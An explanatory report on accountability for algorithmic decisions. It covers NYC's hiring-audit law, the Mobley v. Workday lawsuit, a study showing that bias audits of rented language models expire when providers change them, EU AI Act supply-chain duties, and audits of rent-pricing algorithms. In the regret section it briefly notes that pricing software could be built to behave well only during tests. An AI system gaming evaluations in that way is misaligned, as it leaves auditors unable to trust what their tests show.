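For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that decides the law doesn't cover its use of a tool doesn't have to publish anything or disclose that decision. The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

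The city had trouble finding violations too. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance and the department had found one.

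The penalties can be large, but they will not deter an employer that expects the department to overlook its violations. A first violation costs $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer about $546,000.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells companies to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has more money and staff. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, is in his first year and developed his approach to enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. A month earlier, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers and consumers. Stricter enforcement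 of Local Law 144 would lead to more published audits, but they would still contain the same ratios.

### More than 100 rejections

*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the allegations of Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree who suffers from anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job with much the same requirements as the contract job he was doing there. The insurer Unum rejected an application less than an hour after he submitted it at 12:55 a.m. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics.

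A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail. If employers decide independently and an applicant has a 2% chance at each job, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 13%. If the applicant has a 5% chance at each job, it falls to 0.6%. The timing of Unum's reply is better evidence that software made the decision, but the software could have been applying a simple requirement that Unum itself had set.

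At this stage Mobley only had to make plausible allegations, not prove them. Judge Rita Lin had dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and allowed him to amend it. In July she accepted that the number of rejections, their timing and the alleged bias in Workday's training data together supported an inference that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications.

Lin also had to decide whether anyone could sue a software provider for discrimination in hiring. Federal employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin ruled that a provider may be an agent if its customers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A company that makes spreadsheets isn't liable when an employer uses one to filter out everyone over 40, because the employer chose the criterion. Workday's software allegedly does more,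 by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical provider that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about the design. Lin reasoned that if the provider weren't liable either, nobody would be. She addressed this version of the problem of many hands by letting applicants sue the provider directly.

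Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination and the claim that Workday is an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers. That left the claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### A collective across employers

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers applicants nationwide aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. They qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application and did not recommend hiring them. The employer must also have received the AI's result, unless the software rejected the application automatically.

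Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period. That figure includes rejections where the employer had the AI features switched off, so it is a poor measure of the collective's size. More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the standard for this kind of certification is low. A court first asks whether the applicants have made substantial allegations that they are in a similar position, then examines the question more closely after the two sides exchange evidence. Workday accordingly called the order a "preliminary, procedural ruling" in a statement that the broadcaster KEYT quoted.

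Even so, the order opened up records that no single employer has. Workday hosts the applicants' data, though its contracts forbid it to look at their confidential personal data except under a court order. It can also see which customers have switched on AI features. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and required Workday to identify the customers that used it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She approved a plan for notifying potential members that December.

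In May 2026 another judge refused to make Workday give the applicants its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The applicants therefore have to proceed without Workday's tests of its own tools, whereas New York's law requires employers to publish at least some information.

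The ruling of June 2026 concerned California's anti-discrimination law. Lin let claims under it proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Applicants in other states can therefore use the law too. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable, and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring. She struck out one plaintiff's race claim and a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. She had not given permission to add either. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on a separate question about the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v.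 Workday, Inc*.

### What a claim against the provider can reach

Each employer that rejected Mobley has a record of its own decision but not of the other employers' decisions. An auditor working under Local Law 144 would have no reason to look for those other decisions, and would not consider Mobley's age or disability.

A claim against the provider can also combine records from many employers, which could show a gap that separate audits of each employer are too small to establish. Suppose an employer's tool recommends 18 of 40 applicants aged over 40 and 24 of 40 younger applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.75, but the group is too small to rule out chance. If 50 employers all have these figures, the totals are 900 of 2,000 and 1,200 of 2,000. The ratio is still 0.75, but z rises from 1.34 to 9.5, which rules out chance.

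| | Local Law 144 | *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Each employer or employment agency | The provider |
| Who gathers the evidence | An independent auditor | The applicants' lawyers, with help from court orders |
| When | Every year that the tool is in use | After applicants believe they have suffered harm |
| Groups covered | Sex, race and ethnicity | Age in the collective; race, sex, age and disability in the proposed classes |
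| What counts as a violation | A missing audit, publication or notice | A significant disparity caused by the tool |

Mobley's 100 rejections helped persuade Lin that his story was plausible, but the injury in the collective's claim is having to compete on unequal terms because of age, so somebody over 40 with a single low score can join. Software that kept rejecting the same individuals, in equal proportions from every protected group, would violate neither Local Law 144 nor the laws Mobley is relying on. The systemic rejection that Bommasani and colleagues measured is therefore not in itself a violation of any of these laws.

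### Do the employers have enough in common?

Workday's main factual objection is that there is no single tool to evaluate, because each customer decides which features to switch on and how to use them. In 2025 Workday added that the effect of one feature would depend on the employer's existing workforce. Lin replied that large discrimination cases nearly always include some branches or regions with no visible disparity, and that statistics can still prove the overall effect of a shared policy. Lin deferred the question of whether Workday's AI really works as a shared policy.

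Lin is now considering that question. In November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the age collective and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday points out that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. It also says that, for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

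Workday also compares the outcomes in the applicants' declarations, which describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a good reason to doubt that the AI explains most of these people's failures. It is much weaker evidence about age discrimination, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected many times by both kinds of employer. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants' scores at the employers that used the features. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the case data doesn't include it. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a substitute.

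If configuration matters as much as Workday says, testing its model in isolation would not be enough either. Someone would need each employer's results and settings, and a common method for comparing them. Neither New York's audits nor the evidence so far in this case provides that.

### Is the provider really an agent?

The legal objections could end the case regardless of the data. Workday relies on a 1993 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin's, that individual supervisors are not liable as their employer's agents. Lin considered the ruling irrelevant to a large company because the earlier judges were worried about people with limited resources.

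Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley in 2024 and cited its own AI guidance, which it later deleted. The Supreme Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Workday used that decision to argue that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive.

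Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that Mobley's theory can survive all this because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent", which no government agency can withdraw. But an agent normally acts under someone's control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang answers that employers keep the right to control the work, even if they seldom use it, because they can switch off a feature, overrule a result or cancel the contract.

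That answer is reasonable for software that rejects people by itself. For software that only makes recommendations, Chang's test treats the provider as an agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they treat its score as one consideration among several. How recruiters use the software could vary between employers, which helps Workday's argument that the question can only be settled job by job. Applicants suing another provider, Eightfold, have avoided the issue by relying on consumer-reporting laws.

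Since October 2025, California's own rules have defined an employer's agent to include anyone who performs the employer's traditional functions on its behalf, even when an automated system makes the decisions. Mobley's side may therefore have a stronger case under state law than under federal law. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain targets for lawsuits because they still make most hiring decisions, and advises them to negotiate audit rights with their providers.

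## Audits of language models that the supplier later changes

New York's yearly bias audits make sense only if a tool stays much the same from one audit to the next. But many operators now rent a language model over the internet instead of running their own, so the provider can change or withdraw it at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how well an audit of such a model remains valid over time. Facchini simulated a venture capital fund and ran the same audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and again five weeks later. The experiment sent 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

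### The same pitch from 216 founders

Each request told the model to act as an experienced investor, read a short pitch and decide whether to invest and how much, in euros. The main pitch was for an AI tool that teaches languages, and only the founder changed between requests. Facchini used 36 names, half of them female, to suggest six origins: White American, Latinx, French, Han Chinese, Kurdish and Roma. Each name appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), which made 216 founders. Each model evaluated every founder 25 times because the same request can produce different replies, so one run took 5,400 calls.

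To compare the models, Facchini used a measure called Cohen's d:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

Here m₁ is the average investment in founders from elite universities, m₂ is the average for the other founders, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the amounts vary. A refusal counts as zero euros. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

A preference for elite universities is not necessarily unfair, and investors may have good reasons for it. Facchini chose this preference because it is large and common among language models, which makes it easier to tell a real change from random variation.

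### Four models, a year later

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Elite gap in 2025 | Elite gap in the successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available in September 2026; OpenAI will shut it down in January 2027 | €16,950 (d = 0.47) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down in June 2026 | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it in May 2026 | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |
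| DeepSeek V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini had used in May 2026 | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |

Only GPT-4.1 was still available for a second audit. Facchini requested the same dated version and sent the same text, but the replies differed. The gap between elite and other founders had shrunk to €12,966 (d = 0.37). In 2025 the model had also favoured French names over White American ones (d = 0.30), but a year later it no longer did. When Facchini repeated the run five weeks after that, the elite preference was almost the same (d = 0.38), which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary fluctuation.

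The evidence for the overall change is stronger than the evidence for any part of it. A joint test of nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But no single effect passed the stricter version of the test, which treats the 36 names as the sample instead of the 5,400 calls. With so few names, that test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more in the elite preference, and the observed change was 0.10. An auditor could detect smaller changes by adding names, but making more calls with the same names would help very little.

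Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit can go out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but delivers it differently, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider removes the model or puts another one behind the same name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the replies do not show the change. GPT-4.1 looks like a case of version drift, though outputs alone cannot rule out a silent replacement. Facchini also did not record the model name that OpenAI's system returned in 2025, so the comparison relies on the code that sent the requests.

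### The preference lasted, but the measurements did not

All 16 runs with the main pitch favoured founders from elite universities, with effect sizes (d) between 0.17 and 0.88. In October 2026 Facchini also tested six models on six pitches, including bookkeeping software, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

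An auditor who reported in 2025 that these models favoured elite founders would therefore still have been right about their successors, but wrong about the size of the preference. For Mistral, whether the old estimate is too high or too low for the new model depends on the measure. The gap in euros fell by about a fifth from one model to the next, while d more than doubled because the new model's investments varied much less (the standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000).

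DeepSeek's successor changed how the preference showed up. Among founders who received money, the elite gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403, which looks like progress. But the gap in the chance of receiving any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. The overall funding rates imply that the old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, a ratio of 0.89. The new one funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. If universities were a protected characteristic, the old model would have passed the four-fifths rule and its replacement would have failed. An audit that looked only at the amounts invested would have missed this. (For Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, Facchini tested the successor a year after the original, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference.)

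Some models' results also changed within weeks. The elite gap for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from about €37,000 in September to €71,000 in October, under the same name and with the same settings. Facchini ran the model only twice, so nobody can tell from these data whether Anthropic had changed something or the model's results vary that much anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. An auditor who tests such a model once can't know how typical the result is.

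The simulation is weak evidence of how much money real founders lose. The pitch was four sentences long, with no revenue figures and no meeting with the founder, and a model given more information might put less weight on the university. A real fund would write its own instructions, and its partners could overrule the model. Facchini also did not check whether people associate the 36 names with the intended origins. These limits matter less for the finding that audited models become unavailable, because the providers retired the same models for paying customers.

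### Where the bias is and who controls the model

Facchini's explanation, called "evidence anchoring", is based on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and whether the organisation accountable for the decisions also controls changes to the model. The table shows what follows from each combination.

| | The operator controls changes | The provider controls changes |
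|---|---|---|
| **The property belongs to one model**, such as an isolated flaw | The audit holds until the operator changes the model | The audit can expire without the operator knowing, and the flaw may go too |
| **The property belongs to a class of models**, such as a bias from similar training data | The bias probably survives a change, and the operator knows when to measure it again | The bias survives, but the measurement can expire without the operator knowing |

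A fund that downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) and runs it on its own computers belongs in the left-hand column. Facchini's experiment covers only the bottom right-hand cell, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The experiment is good evidence that the situation in that cell exists, but the rest of the table is still untested.

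The case in the bottom right-hand cell is also a problem when several operators are involved. If ten funds rent models from five providers, a founder from the University of Utah is likely to face the same preference at most of the funds. Bone and colleagues found something similar when models from ten providers chose between job candidates. A change by one provider also affects all its customers at once. On 8 October 2026, every audit of a system that requested Gemini 3.7 Flash went out of date, no matter which operator had paid for the audit.

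### How much warning providers give

Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI in October 2026.

| Company | Promised notice before retiring a generally available model | Notice given in this study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet |
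| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unknown |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

None of these promises covers the full year for which New York accepts an audit. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees notice or a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

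### Would the proposed remedies work?

Facchini's first proposal is to audit classes of models, such as a provider's successive models, instead of one model at a time. In this experiment, a class audit would have correctly predicted that new models would favour elite founders. But a fund could not have used it to check whether its current model stayed within a set limit, because the size of the preference varied so much. The size also varied with the pitch, by a factor of 2.7 for Mistral's model, so each operator would still have to test its own use. Sixteen biased runs are a good reason to expect bias in the next model, but a class audit that found no bias would be less informative, because the next model could have a flaw that the earlier ones lacked.

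The second proposal is to label every reply with the model that produced it. This would have exposed Google's replacement immediately, but it would not have explained the change in Claude Fable 5.1, whose replies carried the same label in September and October. To catch version drift, the label would also have to identify the filters, settings and infrastructure in use. Anthropic makes the firmest promise to keep a named version fixed, but that promise does not cover filters, settings or infrastructure.

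The operator has to keep records too. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model the chatbot was using, which instructions the bank had given it and who had approved them, but the information is scattered across software logs and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single tamper-evident log, with shared identifiers so that an investigator can connect the bank's entries to the provider's, and have published software for it. The bank can adopt the log on its own, but the log will show a change at the provider only if the provider discloses it.

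Keeping more records can also create problems. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners and found tension between what companies and outside bodies wanted to record, and resistance from employees. Logs of an AI system often contain information about the staff who use it and the people it assesses. Recording the model version is less intrusive than recording everything a recruiter clicked on, so it seems a sensible place to begin.

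Facchini's third proposal is to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. This works when a provider announces a date. Three months is plenty of time to run 5,400 calls on a replacement, though an audit based on real applicants has to wait until the new model has judged enough of them. Version drift usually has no announced date, so an operator would have to run a small fixed test regularly, and would need several early runs to learn how much the results normally vary. If a hundred operators rent the same model, testing it separately would be wasteful. One body could test the shared model after each change and publish the results, leaving each operator to test its own instructions and data.

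### How far each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argued that examining one organisation at a time no longer fits how companies build AI. In one of its examples, a service that detects faces in a video sends them to a separate recognition service, and a match may trigger a third system that raises an alert. The route depends on what each service finds, so it can differ from one face to the next. AI agents that pass work to one another make the route even harder to predict. Companies downstream inherit any bias in the recognition service and may notice it only when something goes wrong.

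Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps the companies one step further away. The provider of a model often doesn't know what its customers use it for, and the customers don't know how the provider trained it. A proper risk assessment needs to cover both the training and the use, so often no single company can carry one out.

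Combining the companies' separate assessments may not help either, because each company may have tested its component against different criteria, as Cobbe and colleagues warn. A recognition service that is 99% accurate on clear portraits could do much worse on the blurred faces that another company's detector sends it.

Unequal bargaining power makes the problem worse. A large provider can easily do without one customer, while the customer's whole product may depend on the provider. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this lets providers insist on standard contracts that reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim liability for its use. The contracts Facchini read in 2026 support the claim about changing or withdrawing a service. However, Cobbe and colleagues' paper is a conceptual argument and deliberately proposes no concrete technical or organisational remedies. They also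 accept that it will sometimes be right to hold a single organisation to account.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping the harm a chain has caused someone (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it in future (prevention). Facchini's imaginary fund could stop using the model, reconsider the founders it had rejected and compensate them, but only the provider could remove the preference from the model itself. A rejected founder has no contract with the provider and probably doesn't know which provider the fund uses.

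### A map with about 9,700 organisations

Outsiders know little about who supplies whom in AI. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) try to find out from public documents. They began with 36 companies and institutes that provide models and searched Google for their deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to list every relationship described in more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other pages. The map contains about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear.

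The map can help a company see beyond its immediate suppliers. For example, it shows that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. It also suggests that the industry is concentrated, since the most connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of the relationships. But Cen and colleagues count reported relationships, so a huge contract can count the same as a small pilot project. They also started from model providers, so those companies were bound to look central.

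The individual entries seem fairly reliable. When Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random against the original pages, 45 were correct in every detail, four could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status. A bigger problem is that the map omits confidential deals, has few sources in languages other than English and covers smaller companies thinly. About 80% of the links in a given month come from a single document.

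An auditor could use the map to find operators that may share a provider, as a first step towards checking them together. But the auditor would need the operators' own records to learn which version of a model a bank uses, and for which decisions, because press releases about partnerships rarely include these details.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to different companies in the supply chain. Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on a rented language model and sells it to employers. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the software company, as the tool's provider, must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it and monitor it throughout its life. Each employer, as a deployer, must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the tool's performance. The language model's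 supplier is the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), it must keep its documentation up to date for companies that build on the model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or another company takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new, high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. When another company takes over these duties, the original provider has to cooperate with it.

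Under a separate test for general-purpose models, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If training the original took 10^25 operations and the software company's extra training took 10^21, the share is 0.01%, and the company remains responsible only for its tool. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that if the company did cross the threshold, its duties as a model provider would cover only its own modification.

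Most of this division is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm VdA gives the new dates for high-risk systems. SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the dates for general-purpose models.

| Duties | Date |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The Commission has been able to enforce these since 2 August 2026; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
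| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act for holding downstream companies responsible for training and testing they could not control, while the company that developed the technology might have no duties at all. The final Act partly meets this objection by giving duties to providers of general-purpose models. But those duties do not stop a provider from changing its model, and Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for such changes.

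Suppose the provider of the language model replaces it under the same name in 2028. The software company's tool may now treat applicants differently even though the company has changed nothing, and the company is still responsible for monitoring the tool. Whether the replacement counts as a substantial modification would depend on whether the company's original assessment allowed for it and on how it affects the tool's compliance. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that they were still in preparation. If fifty software companies rent the same model, each will have to reassess its own tool, but none of the duties described here requires anyone to compare the results.

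## Rent-setting software and the audit of pricing algorithms seller by seller

Operators that share a provider may all inherit the same errors. The provider can also pass information between them. The US government accused RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, of doing this. It sued RealPage in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing and monopolies. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) quotes Attorney General Merrick Garland's allegation that the software let landlords share confidential information and "align their rents".

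The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out RealPage's settlement terms. It describes a product with three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and the other two predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, before and after the landlord offers a new rent. The software then recommends rents, which landlords can set it to accept automatically.

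The judgment mainly concerns nonpublic data, such as the rents tenants actually agreed to pay, their discounts, the number of applications and lease end dates. Anyone can look up the rent a nearby building advertises, but a landlord who knows only that can't tell whether the building is giving new tenants a free month. Software that draws on both buildings' records can account for that discount, which makes it harder for either landlord to undercut the other in secret.

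RealPage settled without admitting the allegations and never had to present a full defence at trial. In its favour, landlords could turn down the software's recommendations. Similar rents in neighbouring buildings could therefore reflect separate decisions or strong local demand for housing.

### What RealPage agreed to

Under the judgment, RealPage may not use other owners' nonpublic data when its software generates a rent. It may train its models on such data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease that is still running. For example, RealPage can't use data from a 15-month lease signed 14 months ago, because the data is old enough but the lease is still running. RealPage may use other owners' rents to train only the model that predicts renewals after an offer, and no model may identify geographic effects smaller than a state.

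As an exception, RealPage may supplement a building's data with another owner's until the building has two years of its own, but only if comparable data isn't available from the landlord's other buildings. The borrowed data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may not use the same data for competing owners in one area.

Other terms require that if a landlord limits how far the recommended rent can rise in a day, the same percentage limit applies to falls. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make it harder to reject them. It also may not host discussions among its customers about pricing strategies or about market trends based on nonpublic data.

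A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. The monitor may interview staff, inspect the software's code, and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models and how the software calculates rents. This is much better access than most auditors in earlier sections had. The monitor reports to the government every year, but the reports are generally confidential, so tenants are unlikely to see them.

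MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval on 18 May 2026, although its summary calls the approval "preliminary". Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that litigation, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

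The monitor's job is to verify claims about RealPage's data and software. The monitor does not have to estimate whether rents have become competitive, and has no authority over landlords who use another company's software. The judgment lets the government consider appointing the same monitor for other defendants in the case, but the stated reason is efficiency, not to compare their prices.

Even if RealPage follows every term, landlords could use software that reads only advertised rents, and several such programs might learn to keep rents high without exchanging private data. This is generally legal in the United States if the sellers don't communicate. It may already happen in other markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

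### Regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking for this kind of collusion with a statistical test of the prices that a seller actually charged. They doubt that reading the pricing software's code or feeding it invented market data would work well. A neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave, and a company could design its software to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

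The test measures regret, meaning how much more a seller would have earned with different prices if its competitors' prices had stayed the same. The simplest version compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, is stricter. For each price that the seller used, the auditor asks whether another price would have earned more on those same occasions:

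R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost per item, and xₜ(p) is how much the seller would have sold in round t at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for instance every 0.66 with 0.60.

An example from the paper shows why the stricter version is needed. Two sellers offer different products, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The first seller's cost is 0.10 and the second's is 0.20. Competition would lead to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, but both sellers would earn more at 0.60 and 0.66.

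Suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise customers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66.

| First seller's prices | Profit per 100 customers |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.66 for the rest | 17.8 |
| The best single price, about 0.52, for everyone | 17.7 |
| 0.30 for low-value customers, 0.52 for the rest | 19.7 |

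The first seller has no regret by the simple measure, because no single price would have earned more than 17.8. Its calibrated regret is 1.9 per 100 customers, because it could have earned that much more by keeping the discount and charging everyone else less than 0.66, as a competitive seller would.

Sellers can have low calibrated regret even if they take one another into account and their prices move together. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, so they can all raise their prices on Monday and still have no regret. Similarly, rents that rise together are weak evidence of collusion if demand has risen across the whole city.

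### From regret to an audit

The auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues therefore have the seller's software choose its prices partly at random and record the probability of each. If it charges 0.60 with a probability of 1 in 20, the auditor counts each sale at 0.60 as 20 sales. Over many rounds, this gives an unbiased estimate of how much the seller would have sold if it had always charged 0.60. The seller passes if its estimated regret, plus a margin of error, is below a set limit.

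The auditor doesn't need to see the competitors' records, since their effect shows up in the seller's own sales. However, the test can require a huge amount of data. When the smallest probability of any price stays the same from round to round, the margin of error is

δ = k p̄ (1/π + 1) √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T)

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, π is the smallest probability of any price and α is the accepted risk of error. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the highest is 1, the software charges each at least 1% of the time, and the accepted risk is 5%. To get the margin down to 0.1, the auditor needs about 1.7 billion pricing decisions. A landlord who set 1,000 rents a day would take more than 4,000 years to produce them.

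That figure is a worst-case guarantee, and an audit might need much less. Hartline and colleagues list less demanding tests as a goal for future research. The 2025 version of the audit no longer requires the seller to try every price. For prices the seller never charged, the auditor assumes the sales that would make the seller look worst while still fitting the data.

If every seller passes the audit, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could expect to earn more by replacing any of the prices it charges. This rules out high profits in the simplest kind of market, where sellers offer the same product and the cheapest gets every customer. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that each seller then earns at most the margin of one price step, which is one cent per sale if prices move in steps of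 one cent. In such a market, unlike in the example of the ten lenders, good audit results for each seller add up to a good result for the market.

This result applies to the long run, which may take centuries to reach. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, sellers whose algorithms learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to settle near the competitive price, or over 1,600 years at one price a day. Pairs of algorithms that also used the competitor's price did so within 10,000 rounds.

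### A seller that passes while buyers pay 0.74

An auditor who examines only one seller can learn very little about the market from a good result. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), shows this with two sellers with no costs and identical products. A buyer will pay up to 1 and always chooses the cheaper seller. A monopolist would charge 1, while competition would push the price close to zero.

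One seller uses a learning algorithm with no calibrated regret in the long run. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what its competitor does. The probability that this random seller charges at least p is c/p for any p between c and 1, where c is 1/e, or about 0.37. In about 37% of rounds it therefore charges exactly 1, and in the rest it charges between 0.37 and 1.

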